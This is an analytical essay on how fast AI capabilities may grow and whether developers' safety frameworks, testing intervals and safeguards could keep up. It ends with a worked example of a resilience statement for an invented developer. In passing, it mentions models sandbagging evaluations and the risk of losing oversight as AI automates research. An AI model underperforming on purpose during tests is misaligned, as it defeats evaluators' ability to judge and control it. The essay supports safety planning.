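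OpenAI has published a third kind of measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To help developers agree on a common measure, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

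The loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A developer that tracked only the loss would have reported almost no progress in AI over that period. Mowshowitz also mentions possible distortions, including a small test sample and a change in how the models split text into pieces.

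gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, gives the sharp turn a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved its problems around March 2026, it could use two years of accumulated research and unused compute in quick succession. On this view the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should level off.

METR has suggested another reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises a METR note of 5 December about why the loss broke its trend when two broader capability indexes did not. METR's hypothesis is that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, so a gain in prediction may not produce an equal gain in finished work.

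Given these measurements, steady progress at the 2023–2025 pace looks too slow to be a developer's only scenario. The measurements don't show that every company is accelerating or that the acceleration will continue.

### Can capability jump?

The case for discontinuity starts with o3, where a new way of training raised capability by a large amount while the older measure of progress stayed flat. Extrapolating the older measure would not have predicted this gain. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time models began to reason step by step. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

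A model's abilities can also change suddenly while a measure of its progress changes smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A small fall in loss may take a model from never finishing a dangerous task to sometimes finishing it, which is a jump for the purposes of a safety plan.

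The main argument against discontinuity is that measured progress has been steady. METR's doubling time barely changes when critics redo the analysis, even though reasoning models arrived in the period since 2023. Research also needs more than ideas. It needs experiments, and experiments need chips that take time to make and install. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes AI research as having many potential bottlenecks, so it expects overall progress to lag behind the rise in code and experiments. The breaks in the 2026 data also have ordinary explanations. Mythos belonged to a new and larger family of models, and OpenAI may have been working through a backlog.

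Those explanations reduce the chance of another jump more than the harm it would do. If a company releases two years of delayed improvements in six months, its safety engineers still have only six months to respond. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on what counts as a jump. Someone who means a leap with no cause can reasonably call it unlikely. A developer needs a looser test, such as whether a new model could gain more capability between two evaluations than the safety engineers could respond to.

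Outsiders are more likely than the developer to experience AI progress as a jump. A company may train several stronger models internally between public releases, so a series of small gains inside the company reaches everyone else as one large gain. A published scenario should specify whether its dates refer to the first internal version or to the public release.

### Published scenarios and forecasts

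*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the most influential narrative scenario of AI progress. It describes month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. Its two endings, "race" and "slowdown", follow the same rapid rise in capability but differ because people make different choices.

Unlike a climate scenario, the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues was a best guess that aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the story as a firm prediction, and a developer that publishes one vivid scenario should expect readers to do the same.

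The scenario's great merit is that it contains enough numbers to be proved wrong. Its forecasts have since been checked against events and revised several times.

| Date | What the forecasters reported |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. |
| August 2026 | Their forecasts had become slightly shorter. A preliminary analysis in July put the pace at about 75%. |
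| November 2026 | An AI that could replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before accounting for any help from AI.

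By August the forecasters had become somewhat less confident in predictions based on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards as models improve, and the answer greatly changes the forecast. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

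METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

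A developer that copied the February result into its safety plan would have had a forecast on the slow side, and by November the same forecasters would have put it on the fast side. The forecasters deserve credit for being willing to revise, but their revision is also a good reason for a company not to base its plan on any one forecast, including the latest, which depends heavily on redacted evidence from a single company.

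Institutions tend to publish a range of scenarios. The OECD's scenarios to 2030 run from stalled to accelerating progress, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats a plateau, continued growth and a sharp acceleration as plausible. These ranges suit a resilience test better than *AI 2027* does because they include futures in which a developer has spent too much on safeguards too soon. The developer still has to add doubling times and dates before it can calculate anything.

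### What the narrative has to explain

Readers can't see from a table why a doubling time should shorten, so the narrative for each path has to account for compute, AI's role in AI research, and algorithmic surprise, meaning a new method nobody had planned for. The developer's assumptions might look like this.

| Driver | Slow | Fast | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Power and chips run short, so training runs grow more slowly | Training runs grow at the present rate | A delayed large training run finally succeeds |
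| AI doing AI research | Agents write code, but people still choose and check the experiments | Each model shortens the work on the next | Agents test thousands of ideas and find one that people had missed |
| Algorithmic surprise | Small gains that get harder to find | Small gains that come more quickly | One method brings a year's progress at once |

A writer can't choose the cells independently. A shortage of chips would limit experiments, so a writer who combines scarce compute with rapid gains from AI researchers has to explain how those researchers get enough compute for their experiments. Better algorithms can also make up for a lack of chips, and in that case a company that tracks only its compute would think progress was slow while its models improved quickly.

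The developer also has to decide what the story assumes will happen after a jump. If the old trend resumes, the developer gets one shock and then time to recover. If the new method also makes the models better researchers, the jump starts the fast path from a higher point. In the example with four doublings left, a jump of three doublings would leave one, which might take 4 months at the old rate or 2 if the pace also doubled. The story should give the reason for its figure and the earliest sign that the figure is wrong.

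## What AI developers disclose about whether their safety plans can keep up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, but none of the three shows how the company's plan would fare under slow, fast and discontinuous AI progress. The frameworks do contain testing intervals, deadlines and definitions that work only up to a certain speed of progress, which readers can sometimes calculate.

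Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. The oldest is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025, well before METR found that Anthropic was accelerating. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

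### A testing interval is a guess about speed

A developer that tests its models twice a year must be sure they won't become dangerous between tests. The usual protection is a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that sets off the alarm and the level that would be dangerous. If models can cross the buffer in less than six months, one could pass a test in January and be dangerous by June. A developer that sets a test interval and a buffer is therefore assuming a limit on how fast capabilities will grow, even if it never states that limit.

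Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In the current policy's example of ordinary progress, both grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. These figures are illustrative, but they are good enough for checking the 2023 rules.

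| | Ordinary pace (9× a year) | Doubled pace (81× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× |
| Time to use up a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A three-month interval keeps the model inside the buffer at both speeds. A six-month interval does so only at the ordinary pace.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. It explained that its latest tests had run three days late and that the short interval led to rushed work. It also couldn't predict with confidence how much margin a test result left. It thought the risk was minimal for now because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

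These are decent reasons, and a careful test every six months may well be better than a hurried one every three. But they concern the quality of the tests, and the change also lowered the pace of progress the plan could handle. Anthropic still required a test after fourfold growth, which at the doubled pace would have taken less than four months. The six-month limit mattered mainly for improvements made after training, such as better tools, which can add capability with little extra compute.

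Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The information in a report can therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears. The company also analyses the risks of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Analyses triggered by capability should keep up with fast progress better than scheduled reports, provided the tests can still distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. According to a blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best task-based tests of automated research.

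The other developers have also moved away from fixed numbers for when to test. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The 2025 version covers new releases and systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The South Korean company Naver chose similar figures.

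In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its figures with an alert threshold, a test score warning that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. It said it might test more often or move the threshold if the rate of progress made the buffer too small. This rule comes closer than the others to stating that a buffer depends on the speed of progress. But Google DeepMind didn't publish the rate that would lead to a change, so outsiders can't tell whether the pace in 2026 should already have led to one.

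### Thresholds that measure speed

All three companies also worry that AI will speed up its own development, and their frameworks set thresholds for it. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if the rate of progress doubles relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. For this second condition, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

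OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, "Critical", is much further away. It applies when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps doing so for several months. At that speed, about three more generations would arrive during three months of waiting for confirmation. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which applies when a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A company that moved twice as fast as before could meet Anthropic's definition and still be far from OpenAI's Critical threshold.

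The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold that is reached when AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. "Substantially" leaves the company more room for judgement than "twice as fast" would.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled how its threshold applies when discoveries are getting harder. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate and AI tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the speed compared with progress without it. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because the trend might just continue at a steady rate. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration.

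But the threshold also calls for safeguards that have little to do with speed. Zinner quotes the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that, as the company relies on Claude for its own work, it may lose sight of processes that then become hard to understand and control. A developer on the slow path could face the same loss of oversight without ever reaching the doubling threshold, if AI does most of the work and people check less and less of it. The replacement threshold might cover this case, but only once AI can do the whole job.

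### Announcing a threshold in advance

METR questioned Anthropic's account of its own speed twice in 2026. The company's February risk report relied on a staff survey to judge the danger from automated research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found problems with the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. It also said the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

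Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

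The public statement was probably true, but it would also have been true if the factor were 1.2, which would give a very different estimate of how long the safety plan could keep up. A yes-or-no threshold encourages this kind of reporting because the company has to announce a crossing but can describe everything below the threshold as "not yet".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. The evidence was inconclusive, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, judged from METR's wider assessment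 that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

The prospectus changed during this argument. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared that the threshold had been met, relying partly on its expectations of future models. If the July models had crossed it, the announcement came 118 days later, nearly as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

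Allowing for expectations is sensible because a benchmark score shows how fast research was going months earlier, when the company was building the model. A developer that waits for the scores will act late. The prospectus itself describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

An expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a score, though. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models behind this expectation, and gives neither a size nor a date for the speed-up they would bring. METR saw more, but Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including its forecasts of metrics for future models, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

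The consequences of the announcement are unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic must have an outside expert review any heavily redacted risk report that covers "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. But the November finding concerned the company's pace and its future models, and Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. A strict reader could argue that no existing model is highly capable, so the review requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. A plan that can be triggered early by a forecast needs to specify which duties also begin early.

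### Google DeepMind's assumptions

The clearest published assumptions about pace are in a research paper and not in a safety framework. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out what they take for granted before proposing any safeguards. They expect developers to keep using broadly the current methods, see no reason for progress to stop at human level, and think that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Two further assumptions concern the shape of the path:

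- **Approximate continuity.** A modest increase in inputs such as compute and research effort will not bring a large, sudden jump in general capability.
- **Possible acceleration.** AI may automate research and set off a feedback loop, which would leave people much less time to notice problems and respond.

They can hold both because continuity is measured against inputs rather than calendar time. If effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, a model still passes through every stage, but spends half as long at each.

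The plan depends on AI capabilities increasing gradually, because the researchers want to test safeguards on existing models and apply the lessons to slightly stronger ones. For example, they might train models to help people check other models' work, find where this fails, and fix it before the next increase in capability. Tests for dangerous abilities also need a stage at which a model is nearly dangerous, so that researchers have warning. A sudden jump in capability would remove both that warning and the chance to fix safeguards first.

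The method still applies if AI progress accelerates, but there may be too little time to carry it out. The researchers therefore favour safeguards that a developer could quickly apply to its existing way of building models. AI could also speed up safety work, which would help if it sped up that work as much as it sped up capabilities.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 finding that its own progress had stayed steady is consistent with the paper's assumptions. But it is weak evidence that future progress will be continuous, because progress would also look steady in the months before a jump. The paper doesn't test the plan against a jump, and someone who read only the safety framework might not know that the company's technical work assumes there won't be one.

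### When the safeguards are late

Anthropic comes closest to publishing how long safeguards take to build. In February 2026 it set a goal to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026, about three months early. It had described its confidence as moderate and warned that progress might be hard to predict.

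The goal spanned about seven and a half months, during which the time horizon would double almost twice on METR's trend. Outsiders need this kind of comparison. But Anthropic tied the goal to a date rather than a capability, so a reader couldn't tell whether January 2027 would be early enough. Anthropic also treats its Roadmap goals as public aims on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

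A company sometimes believes a safeguard is in place when it isn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on part of Anthropic's usage from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. A plan that allows time only for building safeguards would not account for an eleven-month delay like this.

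The first Anthropic policy required a pause if safeguards weren't ready. Under the current one, the company commits to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other situations, it writes that it would strongly consider pausing, but it doesn't promise to. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

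That argument has some force, but it means the policy is least binding when rivals are close behind and poorly protected, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. A month later Amodei announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models, which went further than the company's written policy required. Investors and the public could not have predicted the pause from the policy.

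OpenAI's rules are simpler. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough. OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). According to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), OpenAI also added an exception that lets it change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, under conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. A critic on an online forum objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. This gap matters more under time pressure, because a company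 can call a half-tested safeguard sufficient and stay within its rules.

Google DeepMind rightly promises to prepare mitigation plans before models reach its critical levels. In its February 2025 framework, it also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. How all three companies would respond if their safeguards were late therefore depends partly on their rivals, so a test of their plans would have to vary the rivals' behaviour as well as the speed of progress.

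### What the law asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a forecast. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories sort their models into tiers of systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. They then estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also leave safety margins that allow for improvements after the assessment.

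The Code also requires risk scenarios, which describe how a harm could come about, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a power grid. They don't have to cover different paths for AI progress, so a signatory could write twenty of them and assume the same rate of progress in each. A probability distribution of dates covers both fast and slow progress, but the signatory doesn't have to work out what the safety plan would do at each date. Signatories send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only as far as necessary to manage the risk.

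Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they decide when to update the framework. They must review it at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. Neither law requires developers to forecast when a model will reach a threshold or to test their frameworks against several speeds of AI progress.

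Laws with fixed review intervals also rest on an assumption about how fast AI advances. At METR's doubling time of about 129 days, the time horizon grows about sevenfold between annual reviews. The quarterly summaries match that pace better, but the public doesn't receive them.

### The same questions for each developer

The table sets the three developers' published texts against the questions that a resilience test would raise.

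| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it assess models? | Every 3–6 months, and when a model is much stronger | At releases and large gains, with no interval | Throughout a model's life |
| How large is the buffer? | Sixfold until 2024, no figure since | No figure | An alert level it can move if progress speeds up (2025 version) |
| When does it expect to reach its thresholds? | Met one in November 2026, on redacted forecasts | No date in its framework | Powerful AI plausible by 2030, in its research paper |
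| How long will safeguards take? | Target dates for some | No dates | Plans in advance |
| What about a sudden jump? | A listed limitation of its risk report | No stated assumption | Assumes there won't be a large one, in its research paper |

Anthropic discloses the most about pace, which gave METR and others much to criticise. OpenAI's text would need the most work because it defines extreme speed but includes almost nothing about whether the safeguards would be ready in time. Google DeepMind has done the best thinking about continuity but has included the least of that thinking in its framework. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several improvements but finds it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

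### Reasons for saying little

Developers' most common reason for withholding details is competition, as it was for the oil companies. A detailed forecast of a future model's scores, with the evidence behind it, could show rivals which research is working. Anthropic's policy also allows it to redact material for legal reasons, for privacy, and where criminals could exploit it. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief justification. This is better than redacting without notice, but it doesn't show readers how a forecast affects the safety plan.

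Developers also doubt that anyone can make the forecasts well. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. That is honest, and a false date could do harm if people relied on it. But uncertainty is a weaker reason for not testing the plan, because a company that can't predict the speed of progress has more need to know whether its plan would work at several speeds. Rivals would also learn little from the longest doubling time at which a developer's safeguards would arrive too late.

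The EU Code also makes it harder to argue that no forecast exists. If the three companies are following the Code they signed, each has already written an estimate of when it will reach its next risk tier, with the assumptions behind it, and the AI Office can read it.

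## Writing a resilience statement for an AI safety plan

A developer that has already estimated for the AI Office when its models will reach the next risk tier could turn that estimate into a public resilience statement by adding what it would do under its safety plan on each date. No regulator has issued a template for this, but some documents contain pieces of one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary company, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a table of facts that companies should report about the models they use for their own research, including scores on a few public benchmarks, how long the models work without human direction, and how the company has stress-tested its safeguards.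 These facts describe the models as they are now, and don't cover what happens if progress speeds up.

The example below adds that. Its developer and figures are invented. Its margin formula and one-page table are illustrations that borrow from the climate guidance and METR, and no company or regulator has adopted them.

### The question and the margin

The developer's focal question is "Will our safeguards be ready before our models cross the threshold?" The answer could change when the developer starts building safeguards, how often it tests, and whether it stops a training run.

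METR's example framework has a risk tier for cyber attacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the invented developer uses this eight-hour level as its trigger, the test result at which it starts building stronger safeguards. It sets the capability threshold itself at 128 hours, or about three working weeks. The trigger is then four doublings below the threshold (16, 32, 64 and 128 hours). The margin is:

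margin = time to threshold − detection delay − time to build safeguards

The timeline starts on the day an internal model first reaches the eight-hour trigger. The developer tests every four months, and a model could reach the trigger the day after a test, so detection takes up to four months. Building takes nine months. The simpler formula n × d − b leaves out the detection delay, so it works only for a company that notices the trigger at once.

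The developer also has to define "ready". It counts safeguards as ready when they run on all of its traffic and outside testers have tried and failed to get around them. This is stricter than counting them as ready on the day the engineers finish, but there is good reason for it, because filters didn't run on part of Anthropic's usage for eleven months.

Some developers won't have a task-length measure for the danger they worry about. They could instead follow a METR template for smaller companies, in which the developer fits scaling laws to its own models and forecasts how much training compute would take them past each threshold. The developer can then use its plans for buying chips to estimate how long it will take to reach each threshold.

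### Four paths

| Path | Months per doubling | Time to threshold | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 months | 32 − 4 − 9 = +19 |
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 months | 16 − 4 − 9 = +3 |
| Accelerating | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2 | 11.8 months | 11.8 − 4 − 9 = −1.2 |
| Jump | 3 doublings at once, then 4 | 4 months | 4 − 4 − 9 = −9 |

The plan works if progress is slow or steady. The models go without adequate safeguards for about five weeks on the accelerating path and for nine months after the jump. For a jump of three doublings, the worst case is four months to the threshold.

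The last row is needed even under Google DeepMind's continuity assumption, because that assumption concerns inputs and the margin is measured in months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that automated research could produce a large jump in a short time, and says that safety margins have to be wider when improvements are less predictable.

### Where the plan breaks

The developer needs 13 months for detection and building, and has four doublings in which to do both. The reverse stress test therefore shows that the plan fails if the constant doubling time falls below 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). The lower end of the confidence interval for METR's doubling time for time horizons since 2023 is about 3.4 months, only a little above the plan's threshold.

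The same sum gives other breaking points:

- If doublings start at 4 months, the plan fails when each one is more than about 14% shorter than the last.
- If progress is otherwise steady, it fails after a jump of more than three-quarters of a doubling, which is three months of ordinary progress.
- On the steady path, it also fails if building takes more than 12 months or detection more than 7.

The jump figure would worry me most if I were reviewing this plan. Outsiders see three months of progress at once in many ordinary model releases, so a jump of three doublings is less far-fetched than it may seem.

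### What the arithmetic leaves out

Each path also needs a short narrative, because the formula treats the detection delay and build time as fixed, but in a real company both would depend on what else was happening.

On the slow path, power and chips run short. Investors ask for savings, and the developer moves a third of its safeguard engineers to products that sell. The nine-month job takes 13.5 months, which still leaves a margin of 14.5 months. The safeguards are finished more than a year before they are needed. In that time, staff test them only against weaker models, and outsiders find ways around them that nobody at the company has tried. Even with a large margin, the developer has to keep paying people to attack its own safeguards.

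The steady path depends on the tests being valid. In month 4 the evaluators find that the model had seen the answers to some of the challenges, so they throw out the result and wait for the next round. Detection now takes 8 months, and the margin falls from +3 to −1. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists sandbagging among the ways advanced capabilities could undermine risk management.

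The accelerating path is harder to write because AI agents, which are shortening the doublings by doing more of the research, could either speed up or slow down work on safeguards. If the agents also help to build the safeguards, and building takes 6 months instead of 9, the margin rises from −1.2 to +1.8. But the safeguard engineers need computing power for their experiments, and the research teams want the same chips. If the engineers don't get enough chips and building takes 12 months, the margin falls to −4.2. The developer should use 9 months until it has records showing that agents shorten the work.

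In the jump narrative, a new training method gives the developer a year's progress in one model. A rival also finds the method and releases a model without comparable safeguards. The sales staff argue that holding back no longer protects anyone, since criminals can use the rival's product. Some safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, have "marginal-risk" clauses for this situation. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting of companies that had signed the EU's Code, the AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The developer has to state in the narrative what it will do, because otherwise an investor or a regulator will assume that it follows its rival.

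### Moving the trigger and adding a halt rule

The simplest fix is for the developer to start earlier. If it moves its trigger down one doubling, from eight hours to four, it has five doublings to act. The first doubling after the new trigger still takes 4 months in this calculation.

| Path | Margin with the 8-hour trigger | Margin with the 4-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | +19 | +27 |
| Steady | +3 | +7 |
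| Accelerating | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Jump | −9 | −5 |

With the earlier trigger, the safeguards are ready in time on the accelerating path, but only by less than two weeks. The drawback is that on the slow path they would be ready 27 months before anyone needed them.

Testing more often also helps. With monthly tests and the original trigger, the margin on the accelerating path would be +1.8, which is better than with the earlier trigger. METR's example framework calls for lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before the model gets new tools, rather than on fixed dates. Effective compute doubles every 3.8 months if it grows ninefold a year, and every 1.9 months if it grows 81-fold, so the tests automatically become more frequent as progress speeds up.

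None of this produces a positive margin in the jump scenario. To get one with four-monthly tests, the developer would have to set its trigger seven doublings below the threshold, at one hour. A model of quite ordinary ability would set off that trigger, so the developer would be building safeguards almost all the time. Even then, a jump of five doublings would leave the safeguards late. The statement therefore needs a rule for when the safeguards are late.

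Under the invented developer's halt rule, if a test shows that a model has gained more than two doublings since the previous full test, the developer stops the training run until it has done a full assessment. The rule also bars the developer from releasing a model that is past the threshold, or using it internally except for testing, until the safeguards are ready.

The two parts cover different jumps. If the jump comes just after the 4-hour trigger, the model is still two doublings below the threshold, and those take 8 months. A test finds the gain by month 4, and the developer can stop training before the model becomes dangerous. If the jump comes in month 8, the model goes from three doublings below the threshold to the threshold with no test in between. Stopping the run is then too late, because the dangerous model already exists and somebody could steal it. METR's example framework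 requires security against model theft before a company develops a model at that tier, but requires customer identity checks only before release. The developer should follow that order and build the security first, because halting releases gives it more time for the customer checks but no extra time to protect a model it has already trained.

A halt also costs money. Suppose the developer loses $60 million in sales for each month of a halt. A nine-month halt under the old trigger costs $540 million, and a five-month halt under the new one costs $300 million. If the company has $400 million in cash and no way to borrow, it can afford to keep its promise only with the new trigger. The statement should include this calculation, since a developer that runs out of money during a halt will probably end it early.

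### Signposts, owners and a review date

| Signpost | Trigger point | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the latest doubling | Under 3.5 months | Test every month and add engineers to the safeguards | Head of evaluations |
| Gain between two full tests | More than 2 doublings | Stop the training run | Chief safety officer |
| Progress on the safeguards | A month behind schedule | Move staff from product teams | Head of safeguards |
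| Discarded test results | Any | Outside evaluators repeat the test within 30 days | Head of evaluations |
| A rival releases a model past the threshold | Any | Board committee meets, and the halt rule stays in force | Chair of the committee |

A trigger point of 3 months for the latest doubling would come too late. On the accelerating path, the third doubling is the first that short, and it ends in month 9.8. Engineers who joined then would have less than four months before the threshold in month 13.4. A trigger point of 3.5 months would be reached after the second doubling, in month 7.2. It will produce more false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to some extra testing and a few transfers.

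The EU's Code requires companies to assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). For a resilience statement, this means the head of safeguards shouldn't also certify that the safeguards are ready. The chief safety officer also needs the authority to stop a training run without approval from people whose bonuses depend on it.

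METR's example framework has the company review it at least once a year. A year covers three doublings at the steady pace, so annual review is too infrequent for a statement about pace. The invented developer reviews its statement every 90 days, the longest gap that Charnock and colleagues would allow between benchmark reports on internal models.

### The statement on one page

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
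| Focal question | Will safeguards be ready before a model can carry out cyber attacks that would take an expert 128 hours? |
| Plan tested | Trigger at 4 hours, full tests every 4 months, 9 months to build safeguards |
| Slow path | 8 months per doubling: margin +27 months. Main danger: neglected safeguards |
| Steady path | 4 months per doubling: margin +7. Main danger: invalid tests |
| Accelerating path | 4 months, then each doubling 20% shorter: margin +0.4. Main danger: safeguard engineers lose computing power to research |
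| Jump path | 3 doublings at once, then 4 months per doubling: margin −5. The halt rule applies |
| The plan fails if | Doublings take under 2.6 months, or each is over 22% shorter than the last, or a jump exceeds 1.75 doublings |
| Halt rule | Stop training after a gain of over 2 doublings between tests. No release or internal use past the threshold without safeguards |
| Money for a halt | $400 million in cash, against $300 million for a 5-month hold |
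| Not in the figures | Invalid tests, staff losses, AI help with building, a rival's release |
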